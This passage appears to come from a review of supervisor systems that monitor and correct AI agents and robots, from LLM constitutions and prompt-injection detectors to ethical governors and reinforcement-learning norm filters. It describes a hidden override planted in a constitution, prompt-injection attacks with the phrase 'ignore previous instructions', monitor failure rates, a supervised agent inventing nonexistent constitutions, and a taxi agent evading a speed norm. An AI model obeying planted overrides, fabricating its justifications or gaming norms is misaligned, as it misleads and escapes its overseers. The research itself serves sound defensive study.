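Watson and colleagues also found that the written code did not fully determine what the Superego did. As a test, they hid an instruction in one constitution telling the Superego to override user requests on a certain topic and have the supervised agent write a poem about trees instead. The Superego obeyed at first, but after users triggered the instruction several more times in a short period, it treated the attempts as suspicious and refused. The developers then edited the ethical floor to state that users could permit such test overrides, and the Superego complied immediately.

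Watson and colleagues call this an "intuitive suspicion" and think it could help a supervisor resist manipulation. They do not report the number of trials, so it is hard to know how regularly it occurs. The resistance would be useful if somebody slipped a malicious rule into a constitution, which is a real possibility because the project includes an online marketplace where users share and adapt constitutions. It would be a nuisance if the rule were legitimate but odd. In either case, nobody could have predicted the refusal by reading the code. At the end of the episode, a single edit to the floor removed the resistance, so whoever can edit the floor can redirect the supervisor.

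A monitor built on an OpenAI model showed a similar influence. It marked acceptable plans "PROCEED WITH CAUTION", and Watson and colleagues traced this to the model's built-in caution about revealing an agent's internal reasoning. None of the chosen constitutions had a rule about revealing that reasoning.

### Watching the messages among agents

Some violations are visible only in the messages that several agents exchange. Gosmar and Dahl propose Sentinel Agents, which monitor a conversation shared by many agents. A Sentinel raises alerts, and a separate Coordinator agent decides how to respond, for example whether to quarantine the sender. In the version they tested, the Sentinel follows the conversation without intercepting it, so it cannot stop a message before the other agents receive it.

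The test used 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Some attacks tried to plant instructions in another agent's input (prompt injection), extract data, misuse tools or impersonate somebody, and others contained or invited false statements. These are mainly problems of security and accuracy, although leaking personal data and impersonating someone are also ethical faults. Gosmar and Dahl deliberately included many difficult benign messages, such as a security discussion that quotes an attack. A model from a third family wrote the messages, so that neither of the two models under test judged its own text.

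| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 500 | Benign messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed text patterns | 130 (26.0%) | 50 (10.0%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 (83.8%) | 57 (11.4%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 (43.4%) | 11 (2.2%) |

The text patterns search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They caught only easy attacks, and all 50 of their false alarms were harmless messages that contained such phrases. Gemma, a language model from Google, caught easy attacks and also 93 of the 135 hard ones. When Gosmar and Dahl counted an alarm from either detector, the patterns caught no attack that Gemma had missed and added 27 false alarms.

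Much of Gemma's large apparent advantage over Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, in finding attacks comes from how the two models use the risk scale. The Sentinel asks each model for risk scores between 0 and 1 and flags a message at 0.7 for prompt injection or 0.5 for any other attack. Gosmar and Dahl used about half of the messages to find a better threshold for Qwen3 and applied it to the rest, where detection rose from 39.7% to 68.9% while the false-alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. A score of 0.5 evidently does not mean a 50% chance of a violation, and its meaning varies between models, so anyone who replaces the model inside a supervisor has to set the threshold again with labelled cases.

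Speed also limits how a designer can use such a supervisor. On a laptop, Gemma took more than nine seconds per message on average, while the text patterns took a small fraction of a millisecond. Gemma is fast enough to raise alerts afterwards, but too slow to check every message in a live conversation before delivery. Gosmar and Dahl found that the overall result was the same when two of the more precise patterns were used alone for 89 of the 1,000 messages and Gemma was used for the rest.

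### Watching a group of mental-wellness agents

*Copewell* (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026) describes an app in which four agents, for users who are energised, anxious, low or calm, talk to people about their emotional state. An Ethics Supervisor monitors all four. It can flag a reply that makes an implicit clinical claim, steer a conversation away from diagnosis, and check that the app's data handling matches its privacy commitments. If it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it overrides the other agents and delivers a crisis response with local emergency contacts. The designers fixed the structure of this response in advance to make it predictable.

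Yenikent and colleagues tested the app on 50 cases of their own. In 20 of them, the user tried to get medical advice, and the app refused every time. The other 30 tested crisis detection. The team reports that the app recognised all 30, set the emergency flag correctly in 29, and had a precision of 100%, meaning that every escalation was appropriate.

These figures are hard to reconcile. According to the same account, the app tended to treat exaggerated expressions of frustration as crises. Some of the 30 cases were exaggerations of this kind, written to provoke false alarms, so it is unclear how all 30 could count as high-risk cases that the app correctly flagged. Even if the app had detected 30 out of 30 genuine crises, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

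The tests also cannot isolate the Ethics Supervisor's contribution. The app's general instructions already forbid it to act as a licensed professional, so it may refuse to diagnose without the supervisor intervening. Yenikent and colleagues report no separate test of how well the supervisor catches another agent's clinical claims or a breach of privacy. They call their work a design study, acknowledge that the testing was internal, and are developing the app as a commercial product. Ten early users gave feedback, which can guide the design but is weak evidence of safety.

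### How stable a model's moral verdicts are

All three designs depend on a model judging the same conduct the same way however it is described. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody was at fault. The researchers then altered the posts or the instructions and counted how many verdicts changed.

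| Alteration | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None; the model judged the same post again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| An irrelevant sentence or detail | 7.5% |
| A cue such as self-justification or other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |

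Irrelevant details thus changed no more verdicts than repetition did. A cue may add real evidence, so some of the changes that cues caused could be reasonable. The point of view and the layout of the instructions add no evidence, but each changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. These two results come from a smaller sample of 100 unaltered posts, which each model judged.

A supervisor may read an agent's own account of its actions or a third-person log. These results suggest that the choice could change the verdict even if both describe the same act. An agent's tone can also matter. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts,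 though, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed in 8.9% of the tests, while those that blamed nobody or everybody changed far more often. Verdicts were also most likely to change after an alteration in cases where a model gave inconsistent verdicts when run repeatedly. A designer can therefore run the supervisor several times on each case and escalate it to a person if the verdicts differ. Asking for more deliberation is less promising, since models that produce long chains of reasoning still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

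Designers can also train a model to be consistent, but this may not make it fairer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that learned to give steadier moral verdicts. Its hedging on one test fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But when the two parties to a conflict each told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often after training. Such a supervisor would sound more certain but still favour the party that reports the incident, who may be the supervised agent.

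### Agreement among people and among models

Comparing a supervisor's judgements with people's will not always settle whether the supervisor is right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva refer to earlier work in which models' moral judgements aligned closely with human ones, but people often disagree about the kinds of cases that are difficult for a supervisor. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, and each pair agreed on roughly two thirds of them.

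Two people choosing at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers use a measure called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.32 and 0.36 for these decisions, but 0.92 when the same three people judged what would benefit the person in the story. They could largely agree on someone's interests and still disagree about the right action. A supervisor that matches the majority in such dilemmas will still contradict many reasonable people.

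By contrast, two annotators who checked a sample of Gosmar and Dahl's messages agreed 97 times out of 100 on whether a message was an attack. The Sentinel's detection rates were therefore measured against fairly clear labels, and they give little reason to expect the same accuracy where people cannot agree on what counts as a violation.

Models disagree with one another about as much as people do. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the posts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found little sign that a shared written code raises agreement. They gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and asked whether other models' answers complied with it. Each pair agreed on around 70%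 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.42 for all three. The questions were hard because the team had written them to force a choice between two legitimate values.

When several models vote on whether an answer violates the code, the designer must decide how many votes count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues looked at questions on which five OpenAI models had given very different answers. All five answers were judged problematic for 9.7% of these questions when a majority of the judges had to object, and for 49.4% when one objection was enough.

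### Ambiguous words and long codes

Some of this disagreement comes from the code itself. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how several models applied 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the tested scenarios. Telling the models how to interpret the rules, for example broadly or narrowly, reduced the differences.

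A single supervisor hides such disagreement because it settles on one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses judges who ask a model what a word in a legal text means. "Landscaping" can mean changing land to make it attractive or maintaining natural features for practical reasons. If the model gives one meaning as fact, the reader may never learn that the case depended on that choice. A word like "manipulative" in an ethical code can cause the same problem. A designer can ask the model to list the rival readings and to escalate the case if they lead to different verdicts.

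Longer codes create another difficulty, because a model may apply a rule differently when it sees many others alongside it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec and 500 exchanges between users and AI systems. Each model judged every exchange against the whole list and against each rule in a separate request. In one exchange, a user asked about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old for sleep, and the AI system called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

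Liao and colleagues score a violation as 1, an unsure verdict as 1/2 and no violation as 0. Since breaking one rule breaks the code, consistency requires

verdict on the whole code = highest verdict on any single rule

and they count an exchange as inconsistent if the two sides differ. With only two rules, the models were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of the exchanges. With all 57, this rose to between 40% and 80%. The models nearly always became more lenient when they saw the full list, including towards a rule that confines an AI system to the objectives it was given.

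The stricter verdict may be wrong. Lawyers also read a provision alongside the ones around it, and one rule may properly limit another. Separate checks can also accumulate errors. If each of 57 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 44% of acceptable actions would trigger at least one. But when the model reinterprets the rules internally, nobody has decided which ones should give way, and a prohibition that the designers meant as absolute may become one consideration among many.

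Requiring the models to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training a model to match its separate verdicts worked better, and so did rewriting the code to state explicitly how its rules relate. Watson and colleagues saw a cruder failure when they loaded 28 constitutions to plan a picnic. The supervised agent referred to only a few of them and justified its plan with others that did not exist. A designer who keeps adding rules to a code should therefore retest the old rules each time.

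### When a suspicion justifies stopping an action

Because a supervisor's verdict can be wrong, its designer has to decide how strong a suspicion must be before the supervisor acts on it. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation. L is the harm if the supervisor lets a violation through, and C is the cost if it stops an acceptable action. Assume that stopping a violation prevents all the harm and costs nothing else. The expected cost of letting the action through is then pL, and the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when

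pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the supervisor should intervene when

p > C / (C + L)

If intervening when there is no violation is as bad as missing a violation, the supervisor should intervene when a violation is more likely than not. If missing a violation is much worse, a weak suspicion is enough.

The probability p depends on how common violations are as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations. The supervisor detects 90% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of the acceptable actions. It will flag 9 violations and about 200 of the 9,990 acceptable actions, so the probability that any one of these roughly 209 alarms is right is 9/209, or about 4%.

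Suppose L is 99 times C, as it might be if the action could injure someone and stopping it would only cause a delay. The threshold is then C/(C + 99C), or 1%. An alarm that is right 4% of the time exceeds this threshold, so the supervisor should stop the action even though the alarm is usually wrong. If L is only 9 times C, the threshold is C/(C + 9C), or 10%. The alarm alone then doesn't justify stopping the action, but it can justify a second check.

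The total costs for the 10,000 actions show how much this matters. The last row assumes that a second check detects 90% of the violations among the alarms, wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, and makes its mistakes independently of the first check. The row excludes the cost of the checking.

| Policy | Total cost if L = 9C | Total cost if L = 99C |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 90C | 990C |
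| Stop the action at every alarm | about 209C | about 299C |
| Stop it only if a second check agrees | about 21C | about 192C |

When L is 9C, a supervisor that blocks at every alarm does more than twice as much damage as having no supervisor. A second check makes the supervisor worthwhile as long as the loss from each check is less than about a third of C. After two alarms, the probability of a violation is about 67%, far above the 10% threshold. When L is 99C, the supervisor should hold the action at the first alarm, and a quick second check can still help it release actions it held by mistake.

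The gain from a second check depends on it making different mistakes from the first. If the same model reads the same prompt at temperature zero, it will repeat its first answer and add no information. A person or a different model can help more, particularly with evidence that the first supervisor did not have.

The measured supervisors are not clearly better than the one in the example. If one action in 1,000 were a violation, the Superego, too, would be correct in about 4% of its alarms at its final rates on AgentHarm. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, where half of the messages were attacks, 88% of Gemma's alarms were correct. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would make only about 0.7% of its alarms correct, so a single alarm would not justify stopping the message even if L were 99 times C. Qwen3 at its original thresholds detected far fewer attacks, but about 1.9% of its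 alarms would be correct, so a single alarm would justify stopping the message at that ratio.

The values of L and C are harder to obtain than the error rates, because they depend on what the principal considers harmful and on who bears the consequences. Watson and colleagues note that unnecessary refusals erode users' trust, so 200 false alarms may do more damage than the sum of 200 delays. In Copewell, missing a suicidal user could lead to a death, so the supervisor has good reason to respond to even a faint sign. Offering a crisis line to someone who was exaggerating does much less harm than calling an ambulance, so a suspicion too weak to justify an ambulance can still justify offering the line.

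## How a supervisor corrects the agent it watches

A supervisor that has good enough reason to intervene still needs a way to change what the supervised agent does. Researchers have tried four main forms of correction, which differ in what the supervisor receives and what it sends back:

| Form of correction | What the supervisor receives | What it sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A proposed action or plan | Permission or refusal |
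| Restricted choice | The situation and every action open to the agent | The actions that comply with the norms |
| Reward | The agent's action and its result | A score that the agent learns from |
| Steering | The state of the agent and its surroundings during operation | An action that the agent must carry out |

The forms overlap, because a supervisor that vetoes every action but one has in effect chosen for the agent.

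### Vetoing a use of force

An ethical governor is a separate component that checks an agent's proposed action and can forbid it before the agent carries it out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues with the first one, which they designed for the targeting system of an autonomous weapon. It handles a proposed attack in four steps:

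1. It intercepts the instruction from the planning software and checks whether the instruction involves lethal force.
2. It gathers evidence about the situation and expresses it as logical statements.
3. It compares these statements with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it.
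4. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It then looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target while doing the least such damage.

The governor's decisions depend on accurate evidence. If its sensors classified civilians as combatants, it would find no broken prohibition and approve the attack. Arkin's team called it "a major assumption" that a machine can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war, and their case studies supplied the facts as part of each scenario. The studies therefore tested how the governor reasons from correct facts, not whether it could get them in battle. Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in the other systems they surveyed, which either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or received it ready-made. Arkin later reused the design with Shim for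 a governor that watches a patient and a caregiver.

A pure veto also fails when inaction is harmful. A governor that only checks a robot's planned route for prohibited actions will let the robot drive past someone who is about to fall into a hole.

### Simulating each action first

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor that they call a consequence engine. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how it works. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action with an internal model of the robot and its surroundings, including the likely movements of other agents. It then scores each predicted outcome for each person and for the robot, with scores such as 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

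If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any safe action. Otherwise it must take the action that is least dangerous to people. The robot normally avoids bumping into anyone, but under this rule it may bump into someone to keep them out of the hole.

Winfield's team tested the engine on small, simple robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for people walking towards the hole. The stand-ins swerved to avoid collisions, so the first robot could save them by getting in their way.

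The robot never fell into the hole. With one person at risk, it succeeded in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of the runs, including both in 9%, and neither in roughly 42%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to noise and starting conditions, which affected who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. But the engine had no rule for choosing between people in equal danger. Since the robot always saved a person who was alone, it might have saved somebody more often if it had committed to one of the two at the start.

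The engine on the e-pucks combined several considerations into a weighted sum and chose the action with the best total. Dennis and colleagues rewrote it so that it compares the interests of people and robots in a fixed order. For each action and each type of actor, their version calculates

total severity = sum of the severity values of all outcomes predicted for that type of actor

The supervisor keeps only the actions with the lowest total for humans, and from those it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

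The order can change the decision. Suppose the robot must either collide with a person, which scores 4 for harm to each of them, or swerve into the hole, which scores 10 for harm to the robot and 0 for the person. An unweighted sum favours the collision, because 8 is less than 10. The rewritten engine compares harm to the person first, so it sends the robot into the hole. Dennis and colleagues concede that this is too rigid, since a robot should perhaps be allowed to come slightly too close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed. Their version also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for robots in the home, where privacy and the duty to report often conflict.

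### What the 2015 verification proved

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine to check it with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. Model checking requires a finite world, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

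They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. They did prove the weaker property that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that this person had fallen in.

A separate calculation of probabilities shows that this guarantee can offer little protection. One of the two people never fell, but the other fell about 72% of the time. The robot could not tell that the people were in danger until at least one of them had moved. By then it had gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and the hole lay between it and the second person. The robot followed the proven rule in all these runs, but it failed to save the second person because an earlier move that had looked harmless had removed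 the safe path.

The team also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, a human colliding with something, and the robot colliding with something. In all 65,536 combinations, the engine chose an action that would drop a human into the hole only if every other action would do the same. It chose an action that would drop the robot into the hole only if it ranked every alternative as at least as bad.

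This shows that the engine follows its priorities if its predictions are right. A faulty simulator could still lead it to the wrong action.

The engine also depends on the options it receives. The first version divided the space into small units and considered all possible moves. Dennis and Fisher describe a later version for Nao humanoid robots that considered only a limited selection generated by the robot's ordinary controller. If none of those options is good, the engine can only choose the least bad one. In 2018 the Bristol researchers were working on an ethical layer that could request more options.

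### Restricting a learning agent's choices

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. Its learned strategy, or policy, contains no readable rules for a supervisor to inspect. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, 2022) therefore left the policy unchanged and restricted the actions it could choose from. At each step, their normative supervisor receives the situation and the list of possible actions, removes those that break a norm, and passes on the rest. The agent then takes the remaining action it expects to earn the most reward.

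The supervisor was tested on the video game Pac-Man, in which a figure called Pac-Man moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. Ghosts can eat him, but once he eats a power pellet they become "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version of the game, a norm forbids him to eat ghosts.

The agent, Pac-Man, can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, and none of these actions is labelled "eat a ghost". The supervisor therefore needs rules that link these actions to the norm against eating ghosts. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. The ghost's next move is uncertain, so the supervisor forbids every action that could reasonably end with Pac-Man eating it.

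#### When no action complies

Sometimes every possible action breaks a norm. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each action is obligatory, works through its rules again, and calculates

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

where a defeated rule is one that the supposed action overrides. It passes on the action with the highest score, or several if they tie, and the agent chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy, which held that a norm in conflict with the fewest others should prevail.

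This method counts rules without weighing them, so an action that breaks one grave rule can score better than one that breaks two trivial ones.

A designer can partly make up for this with norms about how to behave during or after a violation, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They then reran the supervisor on a recorded position in which he had no compliant move. It now recommended only stopping, because any other action would have broken both norms. In a hospital, such a norm could require an agent that has wrongly disclosed a patient's record to tell the patient.

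#### Results in the game

Each row of the table covers 1,000 games by an agent that had learned to eat ghosts for points.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

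The ban on eating ghosts almost eliminated the behaviour without reducing the number of wins. The score fell because the agent could no longer earn points for eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man has to break this norm in only two positions: between two scared ghosts in a narrow passage, and in a dead end with one scared ghost at the exit. The supervisor records each violation, and nearly all of them were of the first type.

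In an early test with only blue ghosts off limits, the agent ate one without breaking any norm. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's square at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared before working out which one was eaten. The supervisor had judged the move correctly from the ghost's state beforehand, but that state changed during the move.

The supervisor was also fast. Its logic program took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions on a laptop, and about 46 milliseconds to evaluate the options when none complied with the rules. A supervisor like this can check every action before the agent takes it, which was impossible for the language model that needed more than nine seconds per message. However, the program rarely had to handle more than 50 rules, and Neufeld and colleagues expect difficulties when an agent must process a lot of data very quickly.

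The last two rows of the table show what can happen when a norm conflicts with what the agent has learned. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, but the agent lost most of its games when it could not eat them. Its policy didn't take the ban into account and kept ranking the forbidden move highest. The next best action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand next to a pellet until a ghost ate him. The ban also created more places where ghosts could trap him. In the last row, the forbidden areas contained food he needed, so he could not win.

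#### Permitted actions that lead to violations

Neufeld and colleagues tried banning power pellets because eating one is harmless in itself but creates the scared ghosts that may later leave Pac-Man with no compliant move. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects more generally that a supervisor checking only the next action may permit one that makes a later violation unavoidable. Such a supervisor would also forbid breaking a norm now, even when complying would force a worse violation later. Alcaraz adds that an agent restricted this way has learned to predict rewards but not violations, so it is badly prepared to choose when every option is wrong.

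Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their supervisor does not plan ahead. They compensated by adding norms against entering dangerous positions, but they point out that a designer cannot always find workable norms of this kind. They also cite Governatori and Rotolo, who proved that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising, even if it has to give up its goal.

Designers can also compute a "shield" before the agent starts work. This filter, derived from a formal description of safe behaviour, keeps the agent out of unsafe states. Neufeld and colleagues preferred to check norms while the agent runs, partly because people can then change the norms at any time. Obligations that arise only after a violation are also difficult to handle in the logic typically used for shields. Methods that first learn where every action leads can be impractical too because, as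 Alcaraz notes, a realistic environment can have too many states to store.

The agent's learning can make violations more frequent. In one variation, Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely for the rest of a game once he had been forced to eat one. He committed 55 violations in 1,000 games, compared with at most about 43 under the plain ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points taught the agent to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible because the agent keeps the reward from a forced violation. They suggest that designers could withhold these rewards.

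### Teaching the agent through rewards

A supervisor that controls the reward can change what the agent tries to do. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) describes such supervisors for agents that distribute electricity in a simulated smart grid. Judging agents apply logical rules that represent moral values, and reward each learning agent according to how well its action respects those values. The learning agents handle continuously varying quantities, so they cannot just memorise a list of permitted actions.

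The learning agents came to comply with the judges' rules and adapted when the rules changed. Chaput and colleagues see several advantages in separating the judges from the learners. People can revise a judge without rebuilding the agents it scores, and regulators or other non-experts can express their standards through it. Several judges can also assess the same agent from different points of view, which gives it more feedback than one judge would.

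But adapting takes further learning. If somebody prohibits an action, a learning agent may keep taking it until enough low scores have changed its policy, whereas Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor would enforce the prohibition at the agent's next step. Rewards are therefore a poor way to stop an action immediately, although they can teach an agent better ways to reach its goal than waiting next to a forbidden pellet.

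#### From reasons to a score

A judge has to convert its reasons into a number. Alcaraz describes one way to do this in AJAR, a related framework that he developed with others. Each judge is responsible for one moral value and has a set of arguments about it, some of which defeat others. For environmental sustainability, "low gas emissions" speaks for an agent's conduct and "high gas emissions" speaks against it. The fact that a device runs only rarely can defeat the second argument. Once the judge has settled which arguments stand, it can calculate

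score = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

and it gives 1/2 if there are none on either side. Three arguments for and one against make 0.75. The formula counts arguments, so a trivial one has the same effect as a serious one. The framework then merges the scores of all the judges with the reward for the agent's ordinary task.

Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward lets it compensate for bad conduct with good performance. If the designer subtracts 100 points for each violation, an agent that can earn 150 points by committing one still gains 50. Alcaraz accepts such compromises between moral values but not for norms, which he treats as binding. A larger penalty helps only if the designer knows the largest reward the agent could find. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation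 would add no further penalty.

#### Learning to expect violations

Alcaraz's remedy, which builds on later work by Neufeld, is to keep violations and rewards apart. His agent, called π-NoCCHIO, learns two estimates for each action *a* in each situation *s*:

- Q_R(s, a), the total reward it can expect from now on if it takes the action;
- Q_V(s, a), the total violations it can expect from now on.

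The agent first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then compares their rewards. Because it counts violations expected in future steps, it can learn to avoid a permitted action that leads to violations later. It can also accept one violation now if the alternative is two later. After each step, a judge adapted from an earlier design called Jiminy combines the views of several stakeholders and tells the agent whether it has broken a norm.

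Learning agents usually give less weight to later events, which would weaken this foresight. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, a violation 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as a violation now (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Alcaraz therefore advises designers not to reduce the weight of future violations in tasks that have an end.

The strict order also has a drawback, which is that the agent will give up any amount of reward to make a violation very slightly less likely. Alcaraz also tested a version with a fixed tolerance for violations. When he allowed one violation, a simulated taxi cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict version did.

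The simulated taxi trained for two million steps in each of several environments. In the simplest one, it learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In another, it reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation. But it learned which actions lead to violations by committing them. This does no harm in a simulation, but it makes the method unsuitable for training a care robot, which would mistreat patients while it learned to respect them.

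In the second environment, the taxi could drive fast in the evening without breaking a norm, so it waited until evening to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent changes its circumstances so that a norm no longer applies. This isn't always wrong. A delivery driver who waits until a street opens to lorries is following the rule as intended. But the taxi made its passenger wait so that it could get round a speed limit, and a supervisor that only counts violations cannot detect this because the count stays at zero.

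People can tell a trained π-NoCCHIO agent whether a norm it knows currently applies, and in a further test the taxi adjusted its driving correctly. But the agent needs more training to follow a new norm. A designer who expects the norms to change could combine this learning with a filter like Neufeld and colleagues', which would enforce a new norm while the agent learns it.

### Steering a robot while it works

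Most of the systems Dennis and Fisher surveyed only reject or rank the actions that another component proposes. But some ethical rules require an agent to do something it had not planned, such as calling for help. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a supervisor, SLEEC@run.time, that can impose such duties on a robot during operation (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Its name comes from SLEEC, a format that other researchers had proposed for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules.

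A SLEEC rule consists of a default duty and a series of exceptions:

if C₀ then do O₀, unless C₁, in which case do O₁, unless C₂, in which case do O₂

If conditions C₀ and C₁ are true, the robot must do O₁ instead of O₀. If C₂ is also true, it must do O₂. A rule can also set a deadline and a fallback duty that applies if the robot misses the deadline.

The team's scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. It guides patients through exercises, reminds them of their diet, and receives data such as heart rate and glucose trends from their smartwatches. Nine SLEEC rules constrain what it does. One of them applies during training:

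- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how the patient is and what they would prefer.
- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

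In a continuous loop, the supervisor monitors the robot and the patient, works out which rules apply and what duties result, and makes the robot fulfil those duties. Its formal model of the rules runs alongside the robot, separately from the software for the robot's ordinary tasks, so developers can add or remove a rule without rewriting that software.

De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the system in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it added negligible execution time and kept the robot to its nine rules, which the team wrote and revised with outside experts. The robot's compliance does not establish that these rules are enough to treat patients well.

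Whether a supervisor's corrections are safe depends on its rules, including the order of their exceptions. According to De Sanctis and colleagues, the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, so a patient who stops because of pain will first hear encouragement to go on. The team chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions and to let the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury. They rely on the robot's ordinary software to deal with severe problems. Without a second mechanism like this, even perfect enforcement of the rule would be unsafe.

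A supervisor can correct an agent more gently by giving it advice. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose an ethical agent that makes recommendations to the agent driving an autonomous car. The driving agent may refuse them. Suppose a pedestrian hurries across the road while the car has a green light. Keeping road users safe is worth 10 points and following the traffic rules is worth 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. If another car is close behind, braking may endanger the passengers, whose safety is also worth 10. The ethical agent then hands the decision to the human driver. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design. The handover would leave the driver little time to understand the situation, with a pedestrian already in front of the car.

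### Judging single acts and judging sequences

Acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. For example, an agent might disclose a patient's age in one message, their postcode in another and their occupation in a third. Each message may be harmless, but together they can identify the patient. A supervisor that judges each message separately would let all three through.

A sequence can also turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 runs of an agent serves a harmful plan, and a certain kind of step is twice as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. A supervisor that sees one such step can raise its suspicion only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. If the steps are independent of one another, each further step doubles the odds again:

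odds of a harmful plan after n steps = 2ⁿ / 999

The probability is about 11% after seven steps and about 51% after ten. If the threshold for intervening is 10%, the supervisor should stop the agent after the seventh step, but a supervisor that keeps no memory of earlier steps would never intervene.

By the sixth step, the agent may have done something irreversible. The calculation also overstates the evidence if one innocent reason explains all the steps. For example, an agent that a company has asked to test its security may take ten suspicious steps in a row. A supervisor that judges sequences of steps therefore has to know what task the agent was given, or it will raise more false alarms the longer it watches.

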